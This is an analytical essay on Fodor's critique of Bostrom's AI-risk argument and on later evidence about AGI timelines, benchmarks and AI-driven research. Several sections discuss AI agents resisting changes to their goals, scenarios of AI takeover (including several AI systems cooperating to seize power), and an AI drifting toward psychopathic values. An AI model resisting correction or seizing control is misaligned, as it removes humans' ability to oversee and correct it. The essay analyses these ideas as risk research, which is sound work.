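Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. A commenter called Zeke went further and said it was "tautologically true" that agents are motivated against changing their final goals. Fodor disagreed, saying it depended on what one meant by "motivation" and "final goal".

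The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) later published a more careful version of Fodor's objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about such machines suppose it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing everybody would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think it is arbitrary to suppose the program could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

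Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider the thought that something is more important than winning without accepting it. Greater intelligence makes a machine less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that belief is false. If "important" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that something is more important than winning is equally false for this program.

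The same reasoning explains why a paperclip maximiser wouldn't normally switch to protecting ecosystems. It would compare the two goals by the only standard it has, the number of paperclips. It might still switch under pressure. In Häggström's example, a stronger machine threatens to smash it unless it changes its goal, and offers to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it does. Häggström accepts that his reply leaves some issues unsettled if there are objective moral truths.

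So Zeke's tautology has exceptions that even Bostrom's side recognises, and Bostrom himself lists several. For instance, an agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) use such cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* to argue against a strong version of the thesis, in which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal works in any environment. They do not dispute the weak version, in which each pairing only has to work in some environment.

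A bigger problem is that we can learn little about real machines from a definition. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise a worthier goal, Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips. His answer is consistent, but it means we can't know whether a given machine is a paperclip maximiser until we have seen what it does. A motive to keep a goal also doesn't ensure that the goal survives, just as a devout person may dread losing their faith and still lose it.

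Fodor is therefore right that nobody has shown that an AI would never change its goals. For this to be reassuring, though, the new goals would have to be better for us than the old ones, and he gives no reason to expect that. Müller and Cannon even think there are arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, which a superintelligent being might come to accept. (They don't advocate it.)

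### Cosmic expansion

Bostrom considers the stakes huge because a superintelligence could take over most of the reachable universe. Fodor thinks Bostrom overlooks two obstacles. The AI might have goals that limit its expansion, such as preserving unspoiled nature, economising on resources or staying within the solar system. It might also run into other civilisations or their AIs. Given the age and size of the cosmos, Fodor calls the chance that ours would be first "infinitesimally small".

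Bostrom argues that even some limited goals could lead an AI to expand into space. An AI whose goals concerned only its home planet could still use distant resources to build better defences or bigger computers for planning. Even an AI with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking forever that it had made 32. Expansion would take few resources, since a single self-copying probe could start it. But this argument works only if expansion is compatible with the AI's goals. It fails if those goals include leaving other planets undisturbed, however few resources the probes need.

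Fodor's point about aliens is weaker. Zeke linked to a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when there are so many stars. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the puzzle comes from multiplying single best guesses for factors we hardly know. In its simplified example, nine factors each lie somewhere between 0 and 0.2. With every factor set to 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations, and an empty galaxy is practically impossible. When the factors vary over the whole range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time.

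Allowing for realistic uncertainties and the fact that we have seen no one else, Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%, depending on which evidence they use. That chance is not "infinitesimally small", though there is still a real chance of competition. Fodor replied that he had only meant to show that Bostrom's argument depends on a view about the Fermi paradox, but his original claim was much stronger.

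### Can safety work come before the machine?

In part 4, Fodor considers whether research could reduce the danger. He says he knows of no major technology whose behaviour people could predict accurately, and whose safety they could ensure, before anyone had developed it. To make an AI safe, researchers would have to understand how its goals form, how they change and how it would behave among people. If they would then know nearly everything needed to build one, Fodor argues, nobody can solve the safety problem before AI is developed.

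Zeke replied that early work can help without giving a guarantee, and that people had rarely tried to make technologies safe in advance, so the poor record didn't prove much. This is a good reply, because the premise Fodor attacks requires only a non-trivial chance of noticeably reducing the risk, and he argues against a much more ambitious claim.

His argument is also in tension with part 2. If AI improves gradually, as he expects, researchers will have years to study systems nearly as capable as the dangerous ones. That makes safety work more promising, but it also suggests that much of the useful work would have to wait until those systems existed.

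Fodor is equally sceptical of Bostrom's proposal to influence the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones and slowing down dangerous ones. Because different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, Fodor infers that a breakthrough comes when the necessary earlier discoveries are in place, and that extra money mostly buys small improvements. Simultaneous discovery does suggest that stopping one inventor achieves little. It is weaker evidence about funding, since two laboratories that made the same discovery in the same year might both have made it ten years later with half the money.

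### Pascal's mugging

Part 5 of the critique discusses the argument that AI safety is worth funding even if all Fodor's objections are accepted, because so much is at stake. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^30 future lives amounts to 10^18 lives saved on average, far more than the number of people alive today.

Fodor compares this argument to "Pascal's mugging", in which somebody uses an enormous but very improbable outcome to get your money. For example, a cult member tells you that the monster Cthulhu will torture a trillion trillion souls forever unless you hand over your life savings. You don't believe it, but unless you give the story a probability of exactly zero, some number of souls will be large enough to make paying look rational. Campaigners for more serious causes could use the same trick, saying that humanity will never spread through the galaxy unless we prevent some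 environmental disaster or political tyranny. Fodor also doubts that anyone's belief about something as abstract as the future of AI corresponds to one precise probability.

Zeke answered that the causes differ in their probabilities and outcomes, and that money spent on one isn't available for the others. Comparing them would lead people to concentrate on a few causes, which may be unusual but isn't absurd. Fodor replied that nobody had shown AI safety would come out ahead in such a comparison.

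Zeke is right that large stakes alone don't make an argument a Pascal's mugging. The probability also has to be tiny, and Fodor declined to give a probability in 2018.

### The AI that Fodor does worry about

At the end of the series, Fodor describes a scenario he finds more plausible than the paperclip maximiser. A broadly intelligent AI develops values like those of a psychopath after interacting with the world for some time. It might become obsessed with ecological harmony, cosmic order or some idea of purity, and have little regard for human wellbeing. It could reflect on its goals and change them. This scenario wouldn't need a fast takeoff, since the AI's values could go wrong long after its creation.

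This is a large concession, because the AI in the scenario is dangerous even though it presumably has common sense. Its ability to revise its goals, which counted against Bostrom in part 3, is now the source of the problem. Fodor recommends more research on how an AI's motivations develop and change. MIRI describes a harmless, small-scale example of training having an unplanned effect. At OpenAI, a scoring system happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The company trained new models on the resulting answers, and several of them began mentioning creatures excessively, though this was a verbal habit rather than a goal.

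Fodor also says he has shown only that Bostrom failed to establish his conclusion, not that the conclusion is false. He thinks AI safety deserves more attention from society at large but gets too much from effective altruists. He admits that fully defending this view would take further arguments.

### One in ten or one in 2,000?

Fodor gave numerical estimates two years later, when he reviewed *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's survival. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 1 in 10. The term covers human extinction and any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Fodor split the danger into four steps and multiplied their probabilities. Shah answered in the comments with his own figures for the same steps.

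| Step | Fodor | Shah | Shah's figure ÷ Fodor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone develops AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| It gains the power to dominate humanity | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| It has a reason to do so | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| It causes extinction or keeps control permanently | 0.1 | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| All four | 0.0005 (1 in 2,000) | 0.012 (about 1%) | 24 |

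The gap between Fodor's and Ord's estimates has little to do with timing. If such an AI were certain to arrive, Fodor's estimate would only double, to 1 in 1,000. Another commenter recalled that Ord also gave it about even odds of arriving this century, so his 1 in 10 implies a risk of about 1 in 5 once it exists.

On the second step, Shah was more optimistic than Fodor, because he expected many AI systems to exist side by side without any one getting far ahead. Fodor was optimistic because, he argued, Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan rose by taking over existing institutions and winning loyalty, which an AI without a body would find difficult. Shah replied that an AI could deal with people through a laptop screen, as everyone else was doing during the pandemic.

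On the third step, Fodor said that Ord had assumed an AI that maximises a reward, whereas people often settle for what is good enough. Shah thought that a single AI with overwhelming power would probably take everyone by surprise, making it less likely that anyone would have solved the problem of its goals.

The last step accounts for most of the difference. Fodor put it at 0.1 because he thought an AI's values could change after it took over, so its rule might not be permanent. He acknowledged that this doesn't help if it has already killed everyone. Shah saw no reason to expect an AI that had subjugated humanity to change its mind in our favour, and gave that less than a 1% chance. Shah has the better argument. Fodor's figure requires that the AI usually spares us and usually gives up control later, and his own psychopath scenario shows that changing values can also make things worse. Replacing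 only this figure with Shah's raises Fodor's total from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 200.

Shah preferred a different version of the second and third steps, in which many AI systems have a reason to seize power and cooperate to do it. He gave about a 10% chance that they would have this motivation and about a 95% chance that they would succeed if they did. He rounded the product to 10%, which brings his overall estimate to about 8%, close to Ord's. Fodor's figures for the same two steps multiply to 1%.

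Fodor treated his steps as independent "to a first approximation", which can greatly lower the estimated risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people like Ord are broadly right about AI, in which case each of the last three steps is 90% likely. Otherwise each is about 1% likely. Each step then has an average chance of about 10%, as in Fodor's estimate, but the chance of all three is about 7%, not the 0.1% that comes from multiplying the averages. This is because the first of the three steps happening would be strong evidence that the worried people were right, raising the chance of the next to about 81% and the last to 90%. Including Fodor's 50% chance that the AI arrives at all, the risk is about 3.6%, more than 70 times his answer.

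Fodor asked readers not to take his numbers very seriously and said he gave them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. But he defended his method as more transparent than Ord's, since Ord hadn't explained how he reached 1 in 10. This is a fair point, because Fodor had written down his steps, which let Shah identify the one he found implausible.

Even at face value, a risk of 1 in 2,000 is too high for the comparison with Pascal's mugging. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, that risk would amount to about four million expected deaths, without counting future lives. How much spending on safety work this justifies depends on how far the work can reduce the risk.

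## 2025 and 2026: Fodor on AGI by 2030, other sceptics and the evidence

In May 2025 Fodor posted another essay on the EA Forum, this one disputing the case for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030. AGI usually means AI that matches or beats people at essentially all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. The post got 134 points, about six times as many as Part 1 of the 2018 critique.

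In 2018 Fodor granted that superhuman AI would probably come eventually, and he argued about what would happen in the days after human-level AI. By 2025 many effective altruists expected human-level AI by 2030 or even 2027, and he argued about the date. These questions are separate, since you could expect AGI in 2028 followed by decades of slow improvement, or AGI in 2090 followed by a takeoff over a weekend. The date AGI arrives therefore would not show whether the 2018 critique was right.

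### The dispute with MacAskill and Moorhouse

Fodor mainly responds to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. They compare the number of human researchers, which rises by about 4% a year, with what they call AI cognitive labour, which rises about 25-fold a year. AI cognitive labour grows this fast because developers use more computing power to train and run models and keep finding better algorithms. They argue that once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will rise sharply and technology will advance much faster.

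Fodor objects that the AI figure includes better computers while the human figure includes only the number of researchers, even though human researchers get better computers too. He is right, but the correction is small. If better tools made every researcher 10% more productive each year, human research effort would grow by about 14% a year, and AI labour would still grow more than 100 times faster.

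He has better grounds for doubting that the 25-fold growth will last. Its components depend on each other, since investors will probably buy fewer chips if algorithms stop improving. Many technologies also improve quickly and then slow down, and he cites the cost of genome sequencing as an example. He thought a slowdown might already have begun. OpenAI was about to withdraw its expensive GPT-4.5 model from its developer service five months after release, and Meta's Llama 4 had disappointed people.

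If AI labour starts at a thousandth of human research effort, it would match that effort in just over two years at 25-fold annual growth, about four and a half years at fivefold growth, and under eleven years at twofold growth. Even a large slowdown would therefore delay that point only by years. But this calculation assumes that research effort can be measured by adding up hours of labour. A thousand assistants who can't tell a good research question from a bad one may never equal one scientist who can. Fodor comes close to this point when he complains that MacAskill and Moorhouse don't explain what they mean by a "cognitive domain".

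MacAskill and Moorhouse also think AI might keep speeding up its own development even without more chips. They cite estimates in which doubling the research effort on a type of software usually more than doubled its performance. If that held for AI research, each round of improvement could produce a bigger one. Fodor points out that the estimates cover only four areas: computer vision, the efficiency of reinforcement learning, and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The estimates for the first two use ten and four years of data respectively, and the paper that presents all four warns of serious problems with the methods. Fodor is right that this is weak evidence for a feedback loop in general research ability, but it isn't evidence against one.

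One of the paper's two authors replied in the comments that there was no obvious reason why returns should shrink faster in a broad field than in a narrow one, since a game like checkers may run out of good ideas quite soon. But the co-author conceded being "not strongly sold" on an explosion driven by software alone, putting the chance at perhaps 40%, and thought AGI by 2030 looked less likely than it had six months or a year earlier.

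The co-author denied that the paper predicts AGI by 2030. But Fodor had quoted its expectation that, within five years, models would surpass the best human researchers in "basically every important cognitive domain". That is hard to reconcile with the denial, so Fodor's reading was reasonable. Still, the main argument doesn't depend on AGI in the strict sense. According to the co-author, AI could make technology and the economy grow perhaps ten times faster even if people remained better at some things.

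### Fodor's case against benchmarks

Three months before the post, Fodor (2025) argued in *Line Goes Up?* that high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are little evidence of ability at real work, because test questions leak into the training data and developers tune their models to the tests. On the science benchmark SciEval, GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the physics questions that were already public, but only 26% of the newly generated ones.

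Irrelevant details can also cause models to make mistakes. In one study of arithmetic problems, adding a detail that didn't affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65 percentage points. The drop was 17 points for o1-preview, an early "reasoning model", which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. A person who understood the problem shouldn't lose even 17 points, but the weakness was evidently smaller in the newer kind of model.

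Two of his criticisms of tests became important later. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, requires only numerical answers, so a model might reach the right number by bad reasoning. RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, consists of seven modest and clearly defined coding tasks. Models could also submit many slightly different solutions and see each one's score, but human participants had little time to do this.

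Fodor concluded that reasoning models still imitated steps from their training data and would not generalise robustly to new problems. In the May post he added that he knew of no case in which language models had significantly accelerated any part of scientific research.

### What other sceptics deny

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, denies that self-improvement would produce sustained, accelerating growth. He argues that good ideas get harder to find. One of his examples is economists' finding that maintaining the usual doubling of computer chip density took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

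The example is less damaging to Bostrom's argument than it looks. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about 20 times in the same period, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If chips did the research, and research effort grew in step with density, those returns would be more than enough for runaway growth. An intelligence explosion is therefore possible even if ideas get harder to find. Thorstad's argument works only if the returns in AI research are much worse than they were in chips.

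Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg reject a different step in the argument, the one from individual intelligence to power. Human brains have changed little in recorded history, but tools and shared knowledge have enormously increased what people can do. So when Bostrom compares humans with gorillas, he may be crediting the brain with what a whole civilisation achieved. This fits well with Fodor's 2018 argument that a superintelligence would need factories and laboratories. The objection is stronger against a single, isolated AI than against current AI, which learns from humanity's written record and already uses our tools.

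The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not spread quickly through the economy, even if it progresses rapidly in the laboratory. They think people can keep control of it with fairly ordinary methods such as monitoring and audits. In his 2025 post, Fodor also expects slow adoption, with unreliable models, supply bottlenecks and slow-moving organisations stretching the effects over decades. He is more worried than they are about control, at least if he still takes seriously his 2018 scenario of an AI with a psychopath's values.

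Someone can believe in a gradual takeoff and still be very worried, because an AI takeover doesn't require one machine to leap suddenly ahead of the rest. Christiano gave Fodor's side some of its best arguments in 2018, yet in 2023 he put the chance of a takeover at 22%.

### Open problems in mathematics

Fodor's remark that language models had not significantly accelerated research is badly out of date. By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI had already made highly significant contributions to research mathematics on its own. The pace then increased, and djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's Claude models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

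In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. They estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

Open problems avoid most of Fodor's complaints about benchmarks, since answers that nobody has yet can't leak into the training data. He objected that a correct number on FrontierMath might hide bad reasoning, but 42% of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Counterexamples, which might need less insight, made up only 21% of the results.

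Fodor could reply that AI has succeeded in another narrow field, since he listed theorem proving in *Line Goes Up?*, along with chess and Go, among the things machines can do without general intelligence. He may be right about general intelligence, but that reply wouldn't save his prediction about new problems, and he would be conceding that AI can transform a science without being generally intelligent.

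The results have no bearing on his 2018 point about experiments, because mathematics doesn't need any, whereas drugs have to be tested in people. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he expects some to follow once people or machines understand the ideas.

Bottlenecks also exist inside mathematics. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, says AI often does in minutes what used to take hours, yet raises overall productivity by only about 50%. On those figures, a piece of work takes about a third less time with AI. The remaining time goes on choosing what to prove, reorganising the material and understanding it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's side had already conceded, in reply to Fodor, that if a task takes a fifth of a researcher's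 time, doing it 1,000 times faster makes the researcher at most 25% faster overall. But dynomight suspects that the old way of working won't last, and part of the bottleneck would disappear if people stopped insisting on understanding everything.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

An intelligence explosion requires AI to get better at improving AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company now has an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

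A second report followed in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main figures:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The percentages are OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finished a task without human help. They address part of Fodor's complaint about RE-Bench, since the tasks were work that researchers wanted done rather than tests. But researchers choose what to delegate, so the tasks in March and October may differ in more than length. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. This variation looks more like Fodor's bundle of separate abilities than a single quantity called intelligence, though the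 abilities as a whole are improving fast.

None of this shows how much faster AI itself improves as a result. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of activity, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks and people still choose the priorities.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) responds to a METR assessment of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. He splits the feedback loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour has to become more effective research, and more effective research has to produce better AI. The first link now looks much stronger to him. On the second, he notes that extra labour has already made research about twice as fast without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments. This rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage could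 still slow research later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". He therefore became much more confident in early automation of AI research, but only moderately more confident in an explosion. Fodor's target shifted between these same two questions.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They analysed 13 OpenAI models using a measure of how badly each predicts a fixed sample of the company's code. This error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

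This could be the feedback loop starting up, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, the rate should drop again when the backlog runs out. A few months of data can't settle which explanation is right. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code.

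In a late 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist makes a similar argument about Anthropic. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may just have adopted the same training method later, though people credit coding agents with its speed-up. The argument is good, but it can't directly explain why OpenAI's pretraining error began to fall faster in 2026, since reasoning training comes after pretraining.

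The slowdown that Fodor thought might be starting in 2025 didn't happen. The top score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the two years before. Fodor could dismiss this as more benchmarks, but he can't dismiss the mathematics on those grounds. All the changes described here are evidence against his doubts about AGI by 2030, but they took months, so they aren't evidence for a takeoff lasting hours or days.

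### Workplaces and power lines

Fodor's expectation of slow real-world effects has better support. In 2025 he cited a Danish survey of workers in 11 exposed occupations, which found that using language models changed earnings and working hours by less than 1%. An increase in code also doesn't bring an equal increase in progress. Anthropic reported that using its Mythos model increased the lines of code added to its projects eightfold, but self-reported estimates of the productivity gain were only about fourfold, and even those should be treated with caution.

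The Danish survey supports Fodor, Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption. But one early survey can't show that the effects will take decades, since companies may need only a few years to change how they work.

Electricity is a harder constraint. The International Energy Agency projected in April 2025 that data centres would more than double their consumption by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours a year. It also warned that grid limits could delay some planned projects.

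These delays are relevant to Fodor's 2018 argument about infrastructure and to his doubts about the 25-fold growth in AI labour. Five years of growth at that rate would multiply AI labour almost ten million times. A doubling of electricity can supply only a tiny part of that increase, even if AI takes a bigger share, so nearly all of it would have to come from better chips and algorithms. But people are already building the data centres, so a superintelligence wouldn't have to start from scratch.

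Slow adoption elsewhere is also weak evidence about the feedback loop, because AI companies can use AI themselves without waiting for their customers to adopt it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers already run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents.
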